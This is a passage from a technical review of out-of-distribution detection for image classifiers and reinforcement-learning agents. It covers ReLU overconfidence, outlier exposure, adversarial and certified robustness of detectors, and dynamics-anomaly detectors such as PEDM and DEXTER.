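Zhang and colleagues argue that only new classes should raise an alarm. A person sorting photos of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog something unknown, and a detector that rejects it wastes the classifier's ability to handle blur. They favor *full-spectrum detection*, which counts corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes as familiar. Under this rule, most detectors' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 0.10. A variant of the older ASH method still did best in the comparison in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution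 Detection* (2026).

The full-spectrum test changes the appearance of the familiar classes but not of the unfamiliar ones. The two groups then differ in both class and appearance, and a lower score could come from either difference. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) matches the changes in appearance across both groups to measure the two effects separately.

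Other researchers want an alarm for any change that may make the network unreliable. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artifacts that make the task impossible. In medical imaging, collecting training data with every possible artifact is often impractical, so rejecting some images with artifacts is safer than relying on the network to handle them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that synthetic images and images altered to fool the network should also be flagged.

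The full-spectrum results support this second position. The convolutional network in *OpenOOD v1.5* classified 76% of the ordinary ImageNet photos correctly, but only 54% of the full-spectrum set, even though every image in that set belonged to a known class. A detector that flagged the misclassified images would score lower for doing so.

When the goal is to prevent errors, a shift that leaves the label unchanged is harmless only if the network can still find that label. The narrower rule makes more sense when the goal is to discover new classes and collect data on them. Neither rule justifies the scores' reaction to the zoomed ostrich. When Yang and colleagues counted both misclassified images and new classes as cases to catch, the maximum softmax probability beat every newer score they tested. On ordinary photos and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.841 for MaxLogit. MaxLogit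 had gained its small advantage on new classes by rating misclassified photos of known classes as more familiar, whereas an error alarm needs to rate those photos as less familiar.

### A wall, a floor and a mug

For a policy, the right answer is an action, and three changes in a delivery robot's building show how the two rules differ:

| Change | Effect on the right action | Alarm only for new content? | Alarm for likely errors? |
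|---|---|---|---|
| Someone repaints a wall | None | No | Only if the policy relied on the old color |
| The floor becomes slippery | The robot must brake earlier | No, if the floor looks the same | Yes |
| The robot must fetch a new kind of mug | It may need a different grip | Yes | Only if the policy can't handle the mug |

A repainted wall is a covariate shift that changes many pixels. A detector that reacts strongly to appearance could stop a robot in every redecorated corridor. But a detector that ignores all paint isn't safe either, because a policy that learned to turn at a blue wall may miss the turn once the wall is repainted.

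The slippery floor changes which action is right for the same camera image, so it isn't a covariate shift, and it adds no new object either. If the floor looks as it always did, even a perfect novelty score for single images would miss the change. The robot could notice it only from what happens after it brakes, so it needs a detector that compares actions with their results.

A mug is a semantic shift for a robot policy trained only on other objects, but the policy may still pick it up if it learned a general way of gripping handles. Which feature has changed matters more than how closely the object resembles the training objects. For a policy trained on mugs, one in an unusual color may look very different but need the same grip, while one with a loose handle may look almost identical to the training mugs but break when the robot lifts it.

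## Why are networks confident far from their training data, and can an adversary hide an unfamiliar input?

A score based on softmax confidence can fail to detect inputs extremely far from the training data, even though these should be the easiest to detect. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence of a large class of ReLU networks approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. The units in a ReLU network output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

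### Confidence along a ray

The simplest case has a single input x and two classes with logits 2x and x. The softmax probability of the first class is

e²ˣ / (e²ˣ + eˣ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The probability the network gives the first class is 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 10. If all the training inputs lay between −1 and 1, the network would be far more confident at 10 than anywhere it had data. At x = −10, it would give the second class a probability of 0.99995.

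A real network's logits are not straight lines, but they bend only a finite number of times. Each ReLU unit switches on or off at some boundary, and these boundaries divide the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within one region, the logits are linear, f(z) = Vz + a. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which traces a ray from the origin. A straight line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so the ray eventually stays in one region for good. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others by a margin that grows without limit, so

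maxₖ pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in V, and it excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate. Hein and colleagues consider the first condition very weak, because ordinary training would hardly ever produce identical rows.

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 only postpones the problem, since confidence still reaches 0.99995 at x = 100. The energy score can fail too. In the example, it is about −2 at x = 1 and −20 at x = 10, so the farther input looks more familiar. It works for negative x, where it rises to about 10 at x = −10.

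Networks are confident far from their training data because of their architecture. *Radial basis function* networks avoid this because they compute their logits from functions that peak at the training examples and fade to zero far from them. An input far from all the examples therefore gets nearly equal probabilities for every class.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit, and pixel values can't. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median scaling factor was 8.1, which pushes many pixels outside the valid range. But after they forced the pixels back into that range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images, so limiting the inputs doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence.

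Some of a robot's readings have no such natural limit. A faulty altimeter could report a height a thousand times greater than any in training, and the lander's policy might then score one engine far above the others. A range check would catch this fault, but not an unfamiliar combination of readings that are each within range.

The theorem also doesn't apply to distances between embeddings, and the same reasoning suggests they work better far from the training data. On the last stretch of the ray, the embedding must keep moving in a straight line, because otherwise the logits would stop changing, so an ordinary Mahalanobis distance grows without limit. Scaling every embedding to length 1 often helps on images but removes this advantage. The theorem doesn't cover transformers either, because attention multiplies functions of the input together and so isn't piecewise linear.

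### Training on outliers

The most direct remedy is to show the network unfamiliar inputs during training and penalize confidence on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the usual loss:

loss = −log p_y(x) + λ · (−1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)

Here x is a familiar input with label y, x′ is an outlier from an auxiliary dataset, and K is the number of classes. The second term is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.3, and it rises to about 4.2 if the network gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%.

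For CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photos from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. On average across other datasets, *outlier exposure* lowered the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100. A house-number network trained with natural photos as outliers could also detect emojis and letters from street signs, so the effect extends beyond the kinds of outlier used in training.

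The benefit of training on outliers depends on which outliers are used. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network memorized the noise pattern and detected other unfamiliar images no better than before. Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise, which raised a CIFAR-10 network's AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.850 to 0.978, but for CIFAR-100 images, which are more like the training data, the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.850. Real photos help more with images this similar, but the standard test overstates their benefit because the photos come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-100 was selected. Li and colleagues also found that training on outliers reduced accuracy on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

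### Low confidence by construction

Outlier exposure lowers confidence where the outliers are, and nothing guarantees what happens beyond them. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtain a guarantee by combining the classifier with two density models, one for familiar inputs and one for outliers. If r is the ratio of the familiar density to the outlier density at x, and both kinds of input are equally common, the probability of class y becomes

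p(y | x) = (r · p_classifier(y | x) + 1/K) / (r + 1)

When r is large, the output mostly follows the classifier's own prediction. When r is close to zero, every class gets a probability of about 1/K, even if the classifier alone assigns one class a probability near 1.

Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and the outlier Gaussians are wider. Suppose there is one of each in one dimension, both centered on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. For a ten-class problem and a classifier that is always 100% confident, the result is:

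| Distance from the center | Density ratio r | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

The narrower density always falls faster, so r must approach zero far away. Meinke and Hein chose this crude model over flows and VAEs because nobody can bound the densities those models assign to distant inputs. The guarantee is weak close to the training data, where Gaussian mixtures can't distinguish one kind of photo from another. On ordinary tests, the method performed about as well as outlier exposure. For example, when a CIFAR-10 network was tested on images of house numbers, the method's AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.988 for outlier exposure.

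The same formula also bounds the confidence over a ball around a point. For each of 200 images of random noise, Meinke and Hein computed a ball in which their model could never exceed 11% confidence on CIFAR-10's ten classes. They then searched these balls for the inputs that other detectors would score as most familiar. The maximum softmax probability, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and outlier exposure all had AUROCs above 0.96 on the original noise, but 0.000 on the inputs found by the search.

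### What an adversary can change

That experiment is an *adversarial attack*, a deliberate search for an input on which a system fails. An attacker can try to hide an unfamiliar input by altering it slightly until the detector treats it as familiar. They can also alter a familiar input to set off a false alarm, which could let them stop a robot as often as they like. Most studies limit how much any pixel can change, often to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, so that the picture looks the same to a person. They also usually assume that the attacker knows the network and the detector completely. This is pessimistic, but a defense that depends on keeping those details secret fails once an attacker learns them.

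Researchers disagree about whether a detector must resist both changes that hide unfamiliar inputs and changes that make familiar inputs look unfamiliar. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, defend only against the first kind. They say a familiar image with a highly atypical perturbation is arguably out-of-distribution, so an alarm can be correct. That is reasonable for a classifier that can decline to answer, but each unnecessary stop by a robot on a busy road may have serious consequences.

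### How far detection falls

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked two detectors for CIFAR-10 networks, with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. One of them, ODIN, detected more than 78% of the unaltered images from every unfamiliar dataset. After changes of up to 8 brightness levels, it missed 69% to 82% of the images from four collections of photos and digits. With 16 levels, it missed at least 97%. The other detector, a classifier trained to be unsure about generated images, never missed more than 48%. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that this network gave too little information to guide their search for effective changes. If so, a better search might get more images past it.

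They also tested *adversarial training*, the standard defense for classifiers, which adds altered images to the training data. The attacker now had to make the network choose a particular class. This succeeded 23% of the time when the attacker started from familiar images and 88% of the time when it started from random noise. Training against altered familiar images had left the rest of the input space poorly defended. Adding 5,000 ImageNet photos labeled "background" to the training data reduced the success rate for altered ImageNet photos from 45% to 7%.

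*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) proposed a more systematic version called ALOE, which trains on altered familiar images and altered outliers together. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested it and many other detectors with changes of up to 8 levels. These are AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets:

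| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, maximum softmax probability | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The detector that performed best on ordinary images ranked every altered pair wrongly. The last column shows the hardest test, because altering both images in a pair can push their scores in opposite directions.

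ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, trains a separate network to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs, using features from a classifier that already resists attacks. The training data include altered familiar images, altered photos of food and artificial features from a generator. ATD is much more robust than the other methods, but its score of 0.693 means it still misranks about three pairs in ten.

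Some earlier defenses looked better because their evaluations used attacks on the classifier instead of the detector. OSAD, for example, had an AUROC of 0.813 under attacks on the predicted class and 0.544 under attacks on the novelty score.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with a search for network weights around which the loss changes little. It averages its results over ordinary images and five attacks, whereas many earlier studies used only one attack. This makes it harder for a defense to score well by resisting only one kind of attack, but a stronger attack might still defeat it.

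### What a certificate guarantees

When one attack on a detector fails, another may still succeed. Meinke and colleagues broke two published defenses with attacks better adapted to them, and this is their main argument for *certified* detectors, where a calculation bounds the effect of every allowed change to the input.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, compute such a bound by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper bound on the confidence. The bound can be far too high because the calculation treats the inputs to each unit as if they varied independently. Their training method, GOOD, therefore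 trains the network to lower the bound on a large set of outliers.

For a network trained on house numbers, this worked almost perfectly. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, no change of up to about 8 levels could push the AUROC below 0.981, and the network still classified 96.3% of house numbers correctly. CIFAR-10 networks had much more trouble with CIFAR-100, even though the allowed change was only about 2.5 levels:

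| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, strongest attack tried | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
| ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0.000 |
| GOOD on the easiest 80% of outliers | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| GOOD on all outliers | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

ACET, by Hein and colleagues, penalizes the highest confidence that a search finds near each outlier. It performed best against the attacks, but its true worst-case score could be anywhere between 0 and 0.745. The full GOOD method narrows that range to almost nothing, but its worst-case score is barely better than guessing, and it is much worse at detecting ordinary unfamiliar images. This is partly because the outliers still included pictures of CIFAR-10's classes after filtering, and forcing low confidence on those also lowers confidence on familiar photos.

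GOOD also works only with fairly shallow networks, which limits accuracy. Meinke and colleagues avoid this by leaving the classifier alone and certifying a separate, simpler network that estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. The final confidence can't exceed

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · q

If q is guaranteed to stay below 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence stays below 0.28, whatever the classifier outputs. The simpler network's last-layer weights are all negative, so growing activations can only lower q. This also removes the overconfidence far from the data. The paper reports almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary detection.

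Another approach, *smoothing*, averages a network's output over many noisy copies of an input, which limits how much a small change to the input can affect the result. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) first clean the copies with a diffusion model. Their certificate works with any architecture and needs no retraining. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) is also based on smoothing.

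All these certificates cover only small changes to a particular input. They don't help if the detector already accepts an unfamiliar image before anyone alters it.

### When this matters for a policy

An attacker in the physical world can often make large changes to an input. Sehwag and colleagues printed custom signs that were not in a traffic-sign recognizer's training data, and 95% of the time it classified them as the real sign the researchers had chosen. A driving policy that relies on such a recognizer could brake for a sign that doesn't exist. The attacker doesn't have to hide these changes from people, so testing with a limit of 8 brightness levels is a poor measure of the danger.

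Most detectors handled random noise well and failed only on the worst-case inputs near it. Results under attack are therefore a poor estimate of how often a detector will miss an accidental fault, such as a broken sensor, because such a fault isn't chosen to exploit the detector's weak points.

An optimizer can cause the same problem without an adversary. Suppose a planner simulates 500 bad plans and the detector has a 1% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one plan gets through is about 99%. A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward may then choose that one, much as maximizing over value estimates exploits their errors. The detector's average performance on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this problem.

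Checking the chosen plan with a second detector that the optimizer never had access to may help. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATD on images altered to fool other detectors, its AUROC fell only from 0.943 to 0.865 at worst, compared with 0.693 when the attack targeted ATD itself. But ATD had been trained to resist attacks, and two ordinary detectors built on similar features could miss the same unfamiliar inputs.

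## How is novelty detected in the states and dynamics an agent meets?

Some changes, like the slippery floor, show only in how the environment responds to an action. Researchers have built detectors for such changes using uncertainty estimates, learned models of the environment, or statistics of recent readings.

### Corrupted readings and changed dynamics

In a *sensory anomaly*, the agent receives corrupted observations while the environment works as before. In a *dynamics anomaly*, the environment responds differently to the same action in the same state, which means a change in P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the state s and the action a. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink et al., 2024) defines both kinds but uses the term "semantic" for changed dynamics, even though no new kind of object has to appear.

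A dynamics anomaly can occur even when each individual state is normal. Suppose one burst of the lander's main engine normally slows its descent from 1.0 to 0.9, but a weakened engine slows it only to 0.95. The lander passed through all three speeds many times in training, so a score for individual states would not flag any of them. Only the combination of starting at 1.0, firing the engine and ending at 0.95 is unusual.

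Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested detectors on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing its tip upward. They multiplied every change in the arm's state by a constant factor. The Mahalanobis distance of single states had an AUROC of 0.537 and a density estimate had 0.554, both close to guessing. A detector that predicted each next state from the current state and action reached 0.948.

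### Uncertainty about the current state

In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier (2019) proposed an early approach that measures the *epistemic uncertainty* of the policy's value estimates so that the system can hand control to a human. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, whereas more data would not remove the uncertainty caused by the environment's randomness.

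One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several value networks from different starting points. If three of them estimate a future reward of 49, 50 and 51, the state is probably familiar. Estimates of −10, 20 and 80 suggest that training did not settle the answer. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turns such an estimate into an alarm by adding a threshold, on the assumption that uncertainty is inversely proportional to the density of the training data:

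σ(x) ∝ 1 / p(x)

Training reduces uncertainty about the state–action pairs in the training data. But nothing forces the networks to disagree about all other pairs, and similar networks may make the same extrapolation errors.

Sedlmeier and coauthors also proposed *policy entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions:

entropy = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

The entropy is 0 if the policy is certain of one action and 1.39 if it gives four actions equal probability. High entropy, like a low top probability, may only mean that several actions are equally good.

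Both scores depend on the state before the environment responds, so they can detect changed dynamics only once these lead the agent into unfamiliar states. In the Acrobot test, detection was much better when the detector used the response. A single network reached an AUROC of 0.868 when the detector compared its prediction with what actually happened, while an ensemble that measured only the disagreement among its predictions of the next state reached 0.587.

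### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built a detector on such comparisons and tested it in seven simulated environments. For each environment, they recorded 10,000 normal rollouts and 1,000 rollouts for each of eight anomalies. Four anomalies affected the sensors, such as noise or slow drift, and four affected the dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity. Danesh and Fern avoided changes that made the policy crash almost immediately, since these are trivial to detect.

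Their model is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations. It produces several samples of the next observation instead of a single prediction. Five such networks with eight samples each give 40 predictions, and the novelty score is their average distance from the actual observation oₜ:

score(t) = (1/40) · Σᵢ |oₜ − ôₜ⁽ⁱ⁾|

The networks can also feed their predictions back in to predict 10 or 20 steps ahead. This helped detect slow sensor drift, whose effect is tiny over one step, but the longer horizon delays detection by at least as many steps. For most other sensor anomalies, predicting one step ahead worked best. On Acrobot, removing the networks' memory lowered the average AUROC from 0.890 to 0.783.

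The AUROC, averaged over four kinds of prediction model, ranged across environments from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor anomalies but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for dynamics anomalies, possibly because the models received past observations but not the actions. The anomalies that were harder to detect also tended to reduce returns more. The lander's average return was 214 without anomalies, 124 to 186 with faulty sensors, and 81 to 118 with altered dynamics.

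The detectors raised alarms five to seven steps after the anomaly on average, but they also raised false alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps. For the lander, the false alarm rate was about 10%, or 50 steps in a normal 500-step rollout. Danesh and Fern consider this far too high for practical use.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues introduced the *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model*, or PEDM, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023). Each of its networks takes the current state and action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The detector draws several samples from every network and keeps only the smallest squared error:

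score(t) = min over m, k of ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖²

Here ŝ⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾ is sample k from network m. Taking the minimum keeps the score low when an outcome is merely hard to predict. Suppose the next value normally varies widely, the samples are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the actual value is 2. The average distance is 2, but the smallest squared error is 0. In a more predictable state, the samples are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the actual value is 1. The average distance is 1, and the smallest squared error is 0.64. The average therefore ranks the normal outcome as more anomalous than the abnormal one, while the minimum ranks them correctly. However, with enough widely spread samples, one may land close to an abnormal outcome and give it a low score.

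According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM beat earlier detectors in almost all of Haider and colleagues' tests with altered dynamics and tied with the recurrent model on Danesh and Fern's environments. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also scores transitions and adds a statistical guarantee.

### Statistics of recent readings

Dust on a camera lens causes similar errors in many consecutive images. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that most earlier tests missed such faults because they added fresh random noise at every step. They trained policies with random noise and then changed only how the noise at one step depended on the noise before it:

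noise(t) = 0.95 · noise(t − 1) + a new random value

A one-step prediction can easily miss this change. If a sensor's errors are +1 and then −1, the reading jumps by 2 even if the true value stays the same, but if both errors are +1, the reading doesn't change. Correlated noise can therefore make consecutive readings easier to predict than before. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the underlying state.

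Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each reading and computes 794 features from them, such as the maximum, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An *isolation forest* then scores the features by splitting the data at random points and counting how many splits it takes to separate one example from the rest. Unusual examples need fewer splits and get higher scores. For example, with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, a random first split between 1 and 20 has a 16/19 (84%) chance of isolating the 20. DEXTER uses a separate forest for each reading and averages the results.

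DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 tests with correlated noise, but did worse on abrupt changes. Nasvytis and colleagues expected this because DEXTER needs a whole window of readings. In a pole-balancing task with severe changes to the cart's actions, its mass or the forces on it, PEDM's AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 and DEXTER's was 0.55 to 0.71. With minor changes, DEXTER usually did better. The researchers suggest combining the two methods.

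Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced the 794 features with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the last reading is to the earlier ones:

similarity = s · exp(−d / σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the last reading and each earlier one, and s and σ are settings. The windows (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 0, 2) both average 1, but d is 0 for the first and 8 for the second. With s = 1.5 and σ² = 4, the similarities are 1.5 and 0.2.

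Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE reduces compute about 600-fold. In their timings, DEEDEE trained in 2.17 seconds, about 550 times faster than DEXTER, which took 20 minutes, and about 110 times faster than PEDM, which took four minutes. These times cover only training, but DEXTER is also slow in use because it computes so many features. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, it needed between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step.

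Aljaafari and colleagues state that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with correlated noise in the observations, but their own results for one test show an AUROC of 0.82 for DEEDEE and 0.87 for PEDM. DEEDEE beat DEXTER in six of these tests and tied in one. In tests of five severe changes to a simulated robot arm, PEDM reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 on four, while DEEDEE never exceeded 0.72. Two features can replace hundreds for some faults, but not a model of the dynamics. DEXTER and DEEDEE also ignore the agent's actions and score each reading separately, so they can miss a broken relationship between two readings, such as height and speed.

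### Nine faults in Lunar Lander

OOD-RL-Bench, the test suite by Mittag and colleagues that uses the lander, compares eight detectors on nine anomalies. Each detector learned from 30 normal rollouts. The suite tests each anomaly on 20 rollouts, with the anomaly starting at step 166 of 500.

The table lists the best detector for each anomaly and the number of steps from the anomaly's onset to that detector's first alarm. A rollout without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

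| Anomaly | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every reading becomes noisy | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Some readings appear in shuffled order | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
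| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | The craft often repeats an old engine action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Dynamics scaling | Every change in state is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradual drift | Changes in state grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Changes are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

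Mittag and colleagues created the first five anomalies by altering recordings of normal flights. The policy never acted on the false readings, so these tests leave out the further problems that wrong actions would cause. For the other four anomalies, the fault was present during the flight.

Kernel density, which scores how rare a state is, detects the stuck actuator because the fault soon pushes the lander into rare states. The detectors receive the action that the policy chose, not the one the craft carried out. The alarm therefore reflects the consequences of the fault and does not show that the method can diagnose engine faults.

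Detection depends as much on the size of a disturbance as on its kind. When the dynamics were scaled so that every change in state was 2.2 times its normal size, PEDM's AUROC was 0.927, but it was 0.608 when the factor was 1.15.

The low score for action-conditioned dynamics may partly come from the benchmark's labels, which count every step after the fault begins as anomalous, even when the main engine is off and the dynamics are normal. If the engine fired on a quarter of the steps, a detector that recognized every altered transition and ranked the others at chance would have an AUROC of only 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625. Even so, PEDM raised no alarm for this fault in any of the 20 rollouts.

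Averaged over all nine anomalies, the detectors rank as follows:

| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Errors in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | A state far from most training states | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Predictions that differ from one another | 0.720 | 131.6 |
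| Autoencoder | A state the network can't reproduce | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | A state far from the training average | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Trajectories that move apart unusually fast | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Deviations that add up over time | 0.495 | 145.5 |

### Comparing scores at the same timestep

Computing these AUROCs by comparing scores after the onset with those before it would overstate how well Lyapunov divergence detects anomalies, because its score also rises during normal flights. Its AUROC by that measure was 0.901, but it was still 0.812 when Mittag and colleagues used normal rollouts and treated step 166 as the onset.

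Suppose a score is always 2 early in a flight and 6 later on, whether or not anything is wrong. Comparing the late part of a faulty flight with its early part gives an AUROC of 1, although the score contains no information about the fault.

*Matched-time scoring* removes this effect. Mittag and colleagues pair each faulty rollout with a clean one that starts from the same random seed, and they compare scores only at the same timesteps. In the example, both flights score 6 at step 300, so the AUROC is 0.5. With this control, the AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539 for Lyapunov divergence and from 0.935 to 0.874 for PEDM. The tables above use the matched figures.

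Comparing a faulty craft with its twin controls only for time. After an engine fault, the faulty craft may still be in the air when its twin is on the ground, and the comparison counts this difference as part of the anomaly. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect the fault through its consequences.

Danesh and Fern compared steps before and after the anomaly began within each rollout, and Nasvytis and colleagues labeled their data the same way. Both started anomalies at random times, but the anomalous steps still came later than the normal ones, so drift could have affected their AUROCs.

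### A good ranking with a late alarm

PEDM ranks faulty steps best but raises its alarm, on average, when more than four-fifths of the remaining time has passed. The alarm is late mainly because the threshold is the highest score on a held-out set of normal transitions. Faulty transitions often score higher than normal ones at the same timestep without exceeding that threshold. Most other detectors set their thresholds at a high percentile of normal scores, which is easier to exceed. The gap between 271.9 and 49.2 steps therefore reflects the threshold rules as well as the scores.

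In their follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores and measured an average delay of 12.5 steps. The two delays are not directly comparable because the anomalies and most of the environments differed. The shorter delay also comes with false alarms on about 5% of normal steps. A detector that ignored its input and raised an alarm at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps, so a short delay can be partly due to chance. CUSUM was the fastest detector on action-conditioned dynamics in OOD-RL-Bench, but its AUROC was 0.470.

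### Beyond a single lander

OOD-RL-Bench's results come from one environment, one trained policy and 20 rollouts per anomaly, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the test suite. Their follow-up covers six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. They chose the strength of each anomaly before running any detector, so the choice could not favor one method. They could control the effects of only four anomalies well enough in every environment: sensor noise, sensor dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator.

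On these four, PEDM had an average AUROC of 0.917, DEXTER 0.905, and a new detector, ACTI, 0.958. ACTI uses one network to predict the next state and another to infer the previous state from the next. Its score is how far the difference between the two networks' log-likelihoods is from normal for that timestep, averaged over the last 20 steps.

The backward network was unnecessary. A version with only the forward network had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised its alarm about two steps earlier, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it instead. Averaging over 20 steps contributed much more. For anomalies of medium strength, it raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added about four steps of delay. Correcting for what is normal at each timestep also helped, but this requires rollouts that follow a similar schedule, unlike those of a delivery robot that may spend its first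 minute in either a corridor or an elevator.

Giving ACTI the actions raised its average AUROC by only 0.010. Mittag and colleagues suggest that the gain is small because the policies nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. The benefit can be much larger for particular faults. When the lander's readings arrived late, the version without actions had an AUROC of 0.517, compared with about 0.68 for ACTI and 0.733 for PEDM.

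## How does offline reinforcement learning detect actions its data do not support?

Knowing the action matters more while a policy is still being trained, because the algorithm compares many actions in each state, some of which may be missing from its data. Missing actions are a central problem in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Researchers want such methods for fields like medicine and driving, where trial and error is dangerous.

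### Why maximizing finds the errors

Many of these algorithms learn an *action-value function* Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Rewards further in the future count for less, because each step multiplies them by a discount γ, often 0.99. For every recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, training moves Q(s, a) toward a target:

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

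This update is called a *backup*. The pair (s, a) comes from the recordings, but the maximum covers every possible action a′, including actions nobody took in s′. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistakes in Q *extrapolation error*.

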